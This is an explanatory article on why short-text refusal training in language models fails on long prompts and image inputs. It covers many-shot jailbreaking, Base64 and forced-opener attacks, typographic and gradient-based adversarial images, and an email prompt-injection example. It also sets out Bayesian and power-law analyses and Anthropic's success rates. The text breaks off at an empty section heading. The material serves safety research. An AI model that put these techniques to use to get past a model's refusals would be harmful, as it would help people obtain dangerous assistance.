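# Long Prompts and Image Inputs as Gaps in the Safety Training of Language Models

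## How refusal training works, and what longer prompts and images added

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every possible next piece, picking one, and repeating. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta turn these programs into assistants and use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach them to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or building weapons. This is called refusal training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its refusal training taught it to decline.

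Developers worked out refusal training when a prompt could hold at most a few pages of text. From 2023 on, models began to accept images and prompts as long as several novels, and some refusals that worked on short text failed on the new inputs.

### From next-token prediction to refusals

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the true token slightly more probable. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. A newly pretrained model has learned a great deal about the world, but it does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that early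 pretrained models had no explicit interface for following instructions. They did not reliably refuse requests either, since an answer to a dangerous question is just one more possible continuation of the text.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between 4 and 9 of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. From these comparisons a second model, the reward model, learned to score answers roughly as the contractors would. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant answered 31,000 prompts, the reward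 model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more probable. No person labelled anything in this step, so the assistant's training on unusual prompts was only as good as the reward model's scores.

InstructGPT rarely refused requests. The contractors who labelled its training data put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were still exploring refusals and worried that a model might start to refuse innocuous instructions. Later developers added refusals to much the same training procedure. For Llama 3, Meta's team paired adversarial prompts with safe responses. It also gathered what it called borderline prompts, which resemble harmful ones but deserve a helpful answer, such as one asking how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Training without borderline prompts can lead to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests.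 In place of reinforcement learning, the team used direct preference optimisation, which does a similar job by training the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

This training makes refusal likely on prompts that resemble the training prompts, but it doesn't write a rule into the model. Developers find out by testing how close the resemblance has to be. Meta's team, for instance, found that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages, and ended up collecting safety data for each language separately.

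### Why the examples were short

Ouyang and colleagues published the lengths of their training prompts, in tokens:

| Training step | Prompts | Median length | Three quarters are shorter than | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 283 | 632 | 2,048 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 64 | 203 | 2,032 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 62 | 179 | 2,044 |

Half of the prompts in the reinforcement learning step were no longer than a short paragraph. This was partly because the model could take in only about 2,000 tokens, and partly because most of the prompts came from customers, who mostly typed short ones.

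The third reason still applied to larger models. Somebody has to read a training example before writing or ranking an answer to it, and Meta's team found it largely impractical to have people do this for long texts because the work is tedious and slow. The team instead used earlier versions of Llama 3 to generate long examples, and got the best balance of results when these made up only 0.1% of the fine-tuning mix. For the preference stage it used only short examples, having seen no harm to the model's performance on long texts. The team made these choices with general skills in mind, such as answering questions about a long document or summarising it. The results suggest that a model can recover its competence on long inputs with few long examples after fine-tuning on short text, but they give no reason to think the same is true of refusals.

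Public safety datasets also consisted of short examples. *LongSafety* (2024), a project to build long safety examples, used two existing datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, as its short-context safety data. Safety tests used short prompts too, according to *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025), and a developer who tests only with them will not notice failures that require a long prompt.

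### The growth of context windows

A context window is the largest amount of input, counted in tokens, that a model can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the usual size was around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could process 1,000,000 tokens or more.

Context windows grew quickly in between. A table by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists a Google model with a window of 8,000 tokens in May 2023 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with 32,000 a month later. In March 2024 Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models with 200,000 tokens for everyone and offered more than a million to selected customers. The wider public waited longer for a window that size. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Claude Sonnet 4 got a million-token window in 2025, and Anthropic dropped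 the extra charge for very long prompts to two of its models in March 2026.

Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the longest context windows had grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023, but that pace has not lasted at the largest companies. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, the specification page for a model released in July 2026, lists a window of 1,000,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Both companies had newer models out by November 2026. Meta claims ten million for its Llama 4 Scout, though the newsletter article *The million token models* reports that the model's recall gets worse beyond one million. Going by Anthropic's *Models overview*, a million tokens is about 555,000 or 750,000 English words; the figure varies because models divide text into tokens differently.

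### Learning from examples in the prompt

A longer context window fits more examples as well as longer documents, and language models can pick up a behaviour from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, illustrates it with translation. The prompt lists a few English terms with their French translations, such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", and ends with "cheese". The most likely continuation is "fromage". Each example in such a prompt is called a shot. The survey notes that the term "in-context learning" leaves open whether the model learns something new from the prompt or only recognises a pattern from its training.

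*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the model with as many examples as its context window would hold, typically between 10 and 100. It found that more examples helped and that larger models benefited more from them. GPT-3's window held about 2,000 tokens, so a million-token window has room for about five hundred times as many examples.

Fine-tuning does not remove this ability to follow examples in the prompt, and it may well strengthen it. Some of the training prompts that contractors wrote for InstructGPT consisted of an instruction followed by several queries with their responses, so the training rewarded the model for following examples. A trained assistant therefore has a strong tendency to continue whatever pattern the prompt sets, as well as a tendency to decline harmful requests. These tendencies usually don't conflict, but many-shot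 jailbreaking brings them into conflict by including a large number of example exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

### How a picture gets into a language model

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. With text, the model looks up each token in a fixed table to get a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. An image has no tokens to look up, so its vectors usually come from a vision encoder joined to the language model.

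The software begins by cutting the image into square patches. A picture 224 pixels wide and high, cut into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The vision encoder, a separate neural network that its developers trained on images paired with text, takes the pixel values and computes a vector for each patch, which reflects what the patch shows and how it fits into the rest of the picture. These vectors are usually of the wrong length and kind for the language model. In the simplest design a projection converts them: it multiplies each patch vector *v* by a matrix *W* that the system has learned, and the result *Wv* has the same length as a text vector. The language model then processes a single sequence,

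*Wv*₁, *Wv*₂, …, *Wv*₂₅₆, *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₘ,

in which the *t*s are the vectors of the user's typed words.

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, list two other ways to make the connection. Cross-attention adds layers that bring information from the image vectors into the text vectors. A Q-Former is a small connecting network that condenses the picture into a fixed number of vectors.

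For its experiments with Llama 3, Meta's team chose cross-attention to connect the vision encoder to the language model. It trained the connecting layers and the vision encoder on pairs of images and texts, and deliberately left the language model's weights unchanged. This stage teaches the system to match images with their descriptions. A developer who also wants the system to refuse harmful requests in images, as it does in text, has to train for that separately or hope that the refusals carry over from text.

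Text and image inputs also differ mathematically. Text vectors come from a finite table, so a word can't be changed slightly, whereas pixel values can change in very small steps, and the image vectors change with them. Azulay and colleagues argue that this makes images a fundamentally different attack surface. It also makes it possible to create adversarial images, whose pixels are adjusted by optimisation to change a model's behaviour.

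Public models began accepting images at about the same time as long prompts. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 could take images, and it made the feature available to paying ChatGPT users that September. Anthropic's Claude 3 models accepted images from their launch in March 2024. In July 2024, Meta released the Llama 3.1 text models with context windows of 128,000 tokens but held back the versions that accepted images because they were unfinished. Image input is now common, and both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra have it.

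### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Long documents and images can also carry prompt injections, which people often confuse with jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads on another person's behalf. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the person writing the prompt is trying to get round the refusals.

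Refusal training affects jailbreaks and prompt injections differently. Forwarding messages is fine when the user asks for it, so a model that declines every harmful request might still follow the injected instruction to forward them. To resist it, the model has to detect that the instruction came from the wrong person. Meta's Prompt Guard, a small model that screens inputs, treats jailbreaks and injections as separate classes for this sort of reason. The two can overlap, since an injected instruction may be for something that refusal training covers, but a success rate for one is weak evidence about the other.

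### What the success rates measure

Most jailbreak experiments report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils under a given attack, as scored by a judge. The judge is usually another language model, because a study may produce thousands of answers. Many experiments also report a refusal rate, the share of responses that the judge classes as refusals.

The refusal rate and the attack success rate don't add up to 100%, because a model can also misunderstand the request, ramble, or give an answer too vague to be useful. Azulay and colleagues had their judges sort responses into refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance and full compliance, and counted only full compliance as a success. Refusal rates can also mislead when the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks in several steps using tools. Hadeliya and colleagues observed that an agent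 sometimes refuses only after it has begun the harmful task, which the refusal rate doesn't distinguish from refusing at once. They also suspected that some of the refusals they saw on very long prompts had little to do with safety training.

Then there are the judge's mistakes. Let *t* be the true success rate, *f* the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes, and *m* the share of real successes that it misses. The study will report

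measured rate = *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f*.

If a judge errs 5% of the time in each direction, a study will report a true attack success rate of 60% as 59%, which is a negligible error. But it will report a true rate of 2% as 6.8%, more than three times the true figure. Judge errors therefore distort results most when attacks rarely work, which is what developers hope for after a repair.

Azulay and colleagues used three judge models, and all three agreed on 84.3% of 3,975 evaluations. Only 24 of the 624 disagreements were between refusal and full compliance. The largest group, 221, were over whether a response was compliance or a misunderstanding. This is fairly reassuring about the clear cases, but three language models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

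Success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Azulay and colleagues counted a request as fulfilled if any of five attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the rate counted this way would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so such rates aren't directly comparable with single-attempt rates. Success rates depend on the choice of test requests too. Meta measured Llama 3 on its own internal tests, and its team acknowledged that outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers.

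One measure needs no judge at all. The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a response; lower means more likely. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the negative log-likelihood is a sum:

−log *p*(response | prompt) = −Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens).

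With natural logarithms, a response with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9 and one with a probability of one half scores 0.7. The score lets researchers see a harmful response becoming more likely long before it appears in a sample of a few hundred answers, while the measured success rate would still be zero. However, it tracks only one wording. A model might give that wording a low probability and still comply in different words. The measure also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold from outsiders.

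## Theoretical arguments that short-text refusal training would not carry over

Most of the theory comes from two papers written in 2023, when prompts were still short and almost always text. One argument is based on how developers train models, and the other on probability theory.

### Two ways for refusal training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks kept working on models whose developers had put a lot of effort into refusals: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

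Competing objectives arise because developers train an assistant to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. In one test, each harmful request also told the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction about the opening is harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, because people who have just agreed enthusiastically rarely refuse in the next sentence. GPT-4 complied with 22% of 32 harmful requests put this way, against 3% of the same requests put plainly. With a neutral greeting in place of the agreement, the figure was 6%, so most of the increase came from the wording of the phrase.

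Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve this problem. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning penalised the model for diverging far from its earlier version and rewarded it for still predicting ordinary text well. Refusal therefore competed with other goals even during training.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its refusal training did not cover. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so some gap is almost certain. The researchers' main example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had evidently learned to read it during pretraining, and it complied with 34% of the harmful requests when the exchange was in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, but 91% of its responses were unclear because it mostly couldn't understand the question. Since the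 more capable model was more vulnerable, the researchers concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity.

These tests show that prompts built on the two principles work. They are weaker evidence that the principles explain why, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood, and the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis.

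### Long prompts and images as uncovered inputs

Wei and colleagues did not test images or book-length prompts, but mismatched generalisation applies to any new kind of input that the model can handle and refusal training has left out. Long prompts fit this description well. InstructGPT's training prompts were mostly short, and Llama 3 needed very few long examples to do well on long texts. When so few are enough, a developer has little reason to collect more, and may never find out that refusal training needed them.

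*From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks, applies both failure modes to models that take images as well as to text-only models. If a model has learned to refuse from text alone, whether its refusals carry over to pictures depends on the vectors the language model receives for them. If the vectors for a picture of a weapon resemble those for a description of it, what the model learned about the description could apply to the picture too. If they are unlike those for any text, the model might still extract enough meaning to answer but fail to refuse.

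Surprisingly, text-only training seems to carry over to pictures of harmful things but much less to pictures of harmful sentences. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to remove harmful knowledge or behaviour. Its version pushed vision-language models away from harmful answers and towards a fixed refusal, so it closely resembles refusal training. After unlearning on text alone, the reported attack success rate on harmful pictures was 0.4%. Unlearning on pictures alone carried over less well, leaving a 13.9% success rate on harmful text. But presenting the forbidden request as writing inside an image recovered up to 58–69% of the behaviours that text unlearning had suppressed.

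The theory of mismatched generalisation implies that refusals may fail outside the range of the training, but it doesn't specify where that range ends. This is a weakness, because the theory is compatible with both a refusal that carries over and one that fails. To be testable, it needs a prediction about what further training would do.

### The Bayesian argument

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, came at the problem from probability theory. Pretraining text has many kinds of authors, and it is easier to predict how a passage will continue after working out what kind of author wrote it. Suppose, then, that a model treats the assistant in a text as one of two characters: one who declines harmful requests and one who complies. It begins with certain odds on each and updates them as it reads. Under Bayes' rule,

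odds of the complying character = starting odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ,

where *r*ᵢ is how many times more probable the *i*th demonstration is if the assistant is the complying character.

Suppose refusal training sets the starting odds of compliance at 1 to 1,000,000, and each demonstration of compliance in the prompt doubles them. Ten demonstrations multiply the odds by 1,024, to about 1 to 1,000, and twenty make them roughly even. If the developer trains harder and lowers the starting odds by another factor of 1,000, ten more demonstrations cancel the improvement.

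| Demonstrations | Probability of compliance, starting odds 1 to 1,000,000 | Probability of compliance, starting odds 1 to 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 97% | 3% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 35 | almost 100% | 97% |

Refusal training lowers the odds of compliance once, but each demonstration in the prompt raises them again, so the length of the context window matters a great deal. If each demonstration takes 100 tokens and doubles the odds, a 4,000-token window holds 40 of them, and starting odds of about one in a trillion would keep compliance less likely than refusal. A million-token window holds 10,000 demonstrations. The starting odds would then have to be one in a number with about 3,000 digits, and it is hard to imagine any training achieving that. Wolf and colleagues remarked that limits on prompt length might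 in theory serve as a guardrail, but developers spent the next year raising those limits.

Their theorem is a more careful version of the same calculation. It writes the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

*P* = *αP*_bad + (1 − *α*)*P*_good,

in which *α* is the starting weight of the badly behaved component. A second quantity, *β*, is a lower bound on the average evidence per sentence: the expected logarithm of how much more probable a sentence written by the bad component is under *P*_bad than under *P*_good. The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the model's behaviour within *ε* of the bad component's level or worse, with a length in sentences of

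(1/*β*)(log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4).

Doubling the odds corresponds to a *β* of log 2, or about 0.69. Because *α* appears inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed amount to the length. Within this framework, only removing the behaviour altogether gives complete protection.

A companion result covers real conversations, where the model writes its own replies. An early refusal stays in the text as evidence for the character who declines, so the user needs more text to overcome it. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker also writes the assistant's answers, so there are no such refusals to overcome.

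The researchers tested the theory on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They couldn't extract a bad component from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and prompted the original model with text from the copy. The original model shifted to the bad behaviour after about three sentences, roughly as their fitted curve implied. The behaviours were traits and opinions, such as agreeableness, so the result is weaker evidence about requests for dangerous instructions.

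They also found that *β* was about five times smaller in the pretrained model than in the chat model. Their open conjecture is that reinforcement learning makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. In the example above, a *β* five times as large would mean that each demonstration multiplied the odds by 32. Six would then be enough, even from the worse starting odds of one in a billion. If the conjecture is right, refusal training could make a model safer on short prompts but more vulnerable to a run of demonstrations.

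### What the argument assumes

This argument assumes that each demonstration adds new evidence. Real demonstrations are repetitive, so the hundredth compliant answer adds little to the first ninety-nine. Suppose the number of times the odds double equals the square root of the number of demonstrations. Reaching even odds from one in a million then takes about 400 demonstrations, and from one in a billion about 900. Because of the extra training, an attacker needs 500 more demonstrations, compared with ten more if each demonstration doubled the odds. Enough demonstrations would still bring the odds to even unless the total evidence had a ceiling, as it would if each demonstration counted for half as much as the one before. Even an unlimited number would then produce no more than two doublings.

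Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built a model of the first kind, in which evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of examples but without a ceiling. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model, up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a particular personality, such as a psychopathic one. The probability that Llama answered in character rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Across five personalities, their model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities in settings not used to fit it. However, saying "yes" to an unpleasant statement is very different from giving harmful instructions.

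The fixed set of characters is a bigger assumption. An assistant might comply with 1% of harmful requests at random, whatever came earlier in the prompt. Its probability of complying is non-zero, but no prompt, however long, would raise it. Such a model is not a mixture of the kind the theorem requires. The paper's abstract claims the result for any behaviour with a finite probability "within the limits of this framework", and the claim depends heavily on that qualification.

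An assistant that has complied with every request so far may still refuse the next one. If the model assigns a 10% chance to that refusal, even ten thousand compliant answers cannot push the probability of another above 90%, but this limit still allows harmful compliance most of the time. A model could in principle learn to treat example exchanges as someone else's text, with little bearing on its own next answer, and the demonstrations would then have much less effect. But users rely on examples to show a model what they want, so it would have to disregard examples of harmful compliance while still learning from the rest.

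### The shape of the curve

The simple model also fails to match the measured effect of many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic found follows a power law in the number of shots, as harmless in-context learning does. Under a power law that falls towards zero, each doubling of the number of shots divides the negative log-likelihood by the same factor. In the simple model's worked example, that factor is 1.5 from 5 to 10 shots, about 10 from 10 to 20, and more than 700,000 from 20 to 40.

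The curve would be less steep if each added demonstration provided less evidence than the last. Averaging might also affect its shape, since researchers usually report a mean over many requests with different starting odds. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, treats it as well established that averaging over different success rates can produce power laws, but repeated attempts are only analogous to added demonstrations.

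Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, asked whether a more flexible Bayesian formula could match the measurements. With two possible behaviours, the one in the examples (*d*) and an alternative (*a*), their formula gives the probability of the next example as

(*w*_d *p*_d^(*Kn*+1) + *w*_a *p*_a^(*Kn*+1)) / (*w*_d *p*_d^(*Kn*) + *w*_a *p*_a^(*Kn*)).

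Here *n* is the number of examples so far, the *w*s are the starting weights, the *p*s are the probabilities of a typical example under each behaviour, and *K* is how much one example counts. The formula separates two possible effects of refusal training. Training might reduce *w*_d, the starting weight of harmful compliance, or it might change the *p*s and *K*, which control how fast examples bring harmful compliance back.

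On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 16.3% relative to the mean probability, compared with 16.8% for a power law and 16.0% for a logistic curve. Most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula extrapolated better from the first 5% of the data, but this result came from small models that the researchers had trained on artificial text. They did not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, and the results would not have supported that claim because rival formulas fit equally well.

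The comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning is more informative. In the fitted formula, tuning lowered the starting weight of unsafe behaviours, but enough examples still brought them back. This matches the worked example, where training changes the starting odds but not the doubling. The pattern may not hold for all training. Arora and colleagues found that in their small models, direct preference optimisation also changed the probabilities within each behaviour. They suggested that developers may use too little computation for tuning, compared with pretraining, to do more than shift the starting weights.

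### Why pixels are easier to search than words

The argument for adversarial images is about how easily an attacker can find an input that works. The points above do not explain these images, which need not contain any demonstrations.

It has nothing to do with the number of possible inputs. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are vastly more such pictures than short prompts. What helps the attacker is that the model's output changes smoothly with the pixel values. Anyone with access to the weights can calculate the gradient, a list of how much the probability of a chosen response would rise or fall with a slight change to each number. One calculation covers all 150,528 of them. For a small change *δ* to an image *x*,

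log *p*(response | *x* + *δ*) ≈ log *p*(response | *x*) + Σ *g*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ,

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient for the *i*th number. The attacker can choose the sign of every *δ*ᵢ so that all the terms of the sum are positive. If each change added only 0.0001 to the logarithm, the total would be about 15, and the response would become more than three million times as probable. These figures are invented and the approximation holds only for small changes, but they show how alterations too faint to see can add up to a large effect.

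Gradients help an attacker much less with text than with images. An attacker can calculate a gradient for a word's vector, but following it usually leads to a point that matches no word in the model's table. The nearest real word may have quite a different effect, so the attacker has to test substitutions, which can work but is slower.

Images can also produce vectors that no sequence of words would, and refusal training on text cannot have covered these directly. A model's output changes smoothly with an image's pixel values, but this alone doesn't guarantee that any image will get past its refusals. Outsiders also can't compute the exact gradient when a company keeps its model's weights secret.

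### Telling a coverage gap from a built-in weakness

The arguments point to two explanations with different consequences for developers. If refusals fail on long prompts or images because the training left them out, the failure is a coverage gap and should close once developers add those inputs to the training. Refusals should then improve even on prompts longer than those in the new training, without making harmless in-context learning worse. *Jailbroken* reports a case that looks like this. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak in the study failed on it. But the training also made the model refuse a harmless role-play request, and it did not stop other kinds of jailbreak.

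If the failure comes from the model's ability to learn from examples, refusal training should help with shorter prompts but stop helping as prompts get longer. Training would raise the number of demonstrations needed to overcome refusal, but each demonstration would have as much effect as before. A developer could remove the weakness only by making the model worse at learning from examples or by teaching it to tell harmful examples from harmless ones.

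A test at a single prompt length can't distinguish these explanations. In the worked example, the extra training cuts compliance from 97% to 3% at 25 demonstrations, but compliance is back at 97% at 35 demonstrations. A researcher who tested only at 25 would think the repair had worked. Researchers have to test longer prompts after the repair and check whether training has changed the effect of each added demonstration or only the starting point.

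The test for images depends on their type. An attacker can make typographic images, which are pictures of written requests, without searching through pixel values. If the problem is poor coverage in training, adding such images to the training data should largely solve it. With adversarial images, the attacker can calculate new gradients from the retrained model and search again. If the old images stop working but new ones succeed, the model may have learned to resist only the images it was trained on.

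## Scaling experiments with hundreds of demonstrations in one prompt

By 2023, researchers had found that a short prompt with a few demonstrations of compliance could weaken a model's refusals. Anthropic then tested long prompts with hundreds of demonstrations. It published the results in April 2024, after privately warning other AI companies. A revised paper appeared that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

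The models in the study are now several generations old, so its success rates are out of date, but its method is still useful. The team measured how refusals weakened as the number of demonstrations grew, then trained models further and measured again. Comparing the results helps distinguish a gap in training coverage from a weakness that comes with in-context learning.

### How the team tested the models

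Each prompt contained an invented dialogue in which an assistant complied with one request after another, followed by the request being tested. The dialogues had up to 256 exchanges, and the longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens. The ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert an invented dialogue history, so the basic form of the attack required the companies' programming interface for software developers.

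One test used harmful requests in four categories: violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. Another asked yes-or-no questions that reveal traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third used 568 harmless questions, such as one from a guitar shopper, and showed the model an assistant that answered such questions with insults.

The team ran all of these tests on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's own model. The team gave only the personality questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and left out Google's models because Google did not provide the probabilities the measurements required. The evidence about dangerous requests therefore comes almost entirely from a developer testing its own model. The yes-or-no personality answers are weak evidence of how the other companies' models would have handled such requests.

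Claude 2.0 also classified whether responses to the harmful requests were refusals. Given about a dozen labelled examples, it agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses.

### Success rates from one demonstration to 205

Anthropic published these success rates for harmful requests to Claude 2.0:

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
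|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The judge erred about 2% of the time, so the rates for one and eight demonstrations were indistinguishable from zero. With more demonstrations, the rates rose in every category and were still rising at the longest prompts.

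Anthropic's summary that the attack did not work at all with 5 demonstrations and worked consistently with 256 slightly oversimplifies the results, which varied by task. With 205 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 still withheld harmful answers to most requests about violence and hate. On the insult test, it insulted users half the time with only about eight demonstrations and more than 90% of the time with 256. On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations made all five models give the undesirable answer nearly every time.

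A separate group within the research team, led by a co-author from outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. On 200 of these requests, the attack with 128 demonstrations succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best other attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model. GPT-4 judged the responses, so the result does not depend on Claude 2.0 grading itself, though it still comes from the same research team.

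Adding demonstrations also lengthens the prompt, and the study did not test equally long prompts of ordinary text. Some later researchers have argued that length matters more than demonstrations. But one of Anthropic's results suggests that length alone was not enough in this study. When the final request concerned deception, demonstrations drawn only from the discrimination category failed, while a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception.

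The Bayesian argument may explain this difference. Examples that all concern one subject are evidence that the assistant complies on that subject, while varied examples are better evidence that it complies with anything. In most of the other categories, mismatched demonstrations worked less well than matching ones, but success still rose as more were added.

### The fitted law

The team also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers that it had prepared in advance. It averaged this over many requests and fitted a curve:

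negative log-likelihood = *C*·*n*^(−*α*) + *K*.

*n* is the number of demonstrations. *C* sets the height of the curve, since with one demonstration the formula gives *C* + *K*. The exponent *α* sets how quickly the curve falls. Each doubling of *n* divides the first term by 2^*α*, which is about 1.4 if *α* is 0.5. If *α* is 0, extra demonstrations have no effect.

The curve approaches *K* but never falls below it, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. With natural logarithms, if *K* were 3, the probability of the harmful answer would stay at or below *e*^(−3), or about 5%.

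When *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

log(negative log-likelihood) = log *C* − *α* log *n*.

This is why researchers call the height of the curve its intercept and the exponent its slope. A high intercept means harmful answers are unlikely when the prompt has few demonstrations. A large exponent means the model learns quickly from additional demonstrations.

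Anthropic describes the intercept as the likelihood of a harmful answer with no demonstrations at all, but this is loose, because the formula gives infinity when *n* is zero. An appendix to the paper proposes a bounded version,

*C*(1 + *n*/*n*_c)^(−*α*) + *K*,

which gives a finite value, *C* + *K*, for an empty prompt. The extra constant *n*_c marks roughly where the demonstrations begin to have a noticeable effect. This version fitted the personality data well even for small numbers of demonstrations, although an additional constant makes any curve easier to fit.

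The law is easiest to interpret for yes-or-no answers, where a negative log-likelihood of 0.69 means the model is as likely to give the harmful answer as not. For paragraph-long harmful answers, the average negative log-likelihoods reached several hundred, so the probability of any particular paragraph was practically zero. Yet Claude 2.0 complied with up to 73% of requests in its own words. For these longer answers, the law describes only how fast a particular wording becomes more likely.

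*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), a study from outside the company, also found the power law in Llama 3.1 8B, though Panickssery had worked on the original study. It is less certain that a power law is the best description, because other formulas fitted about as well when Arora and colleagues compared them. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) instead fits an S-shaped curve to attack success rates in some settings and uses it to predict the rates in others. Both curves can be right, because the power law describes the likelihood of prepared answers and the S-shaped curve describes how often attacks succeed.

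### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *C* is 8, *α* is 0.5 and *K* is 0, and that the harmful answer is a simple "yes". The model reaches even odds when 8/√*n* = 0.693, so

*n* = (8/0.693)² ≈ 133 demonstrations.

One possible repair doubles *C* to 16 and leaves the exponent *α* unchanged, so even odds require (16/0.693)², or about 533 demonstrations. Another keeps *C* at 8 and halves *α* to 0.25, which raises the number to (8/0.693)⁴, or about 17,700.

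| Demonstrations | Probability of the harmful answer before any repair | After doubling *C* | After halving *α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 85% | 45% |

On the shortest prompt, doubling *C* makes the harmful answer about three thousand times less likely, while halving *α* has no effect. The two changes work equally well with 16 demonstrations, and halving *α* works better with more than 16.

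How much this matters depends on the context window. A 4,000-token window fits 40 demonstrations of 100 tokens each, and with that many, either repair keeps the model well below even odds. A million-token window fits 10,000, which is far more than the 533 needed to reach even odds after doubling *C*, but fewer than the 17,700 needed after halving *α*.

### Larger models and harmless tasks

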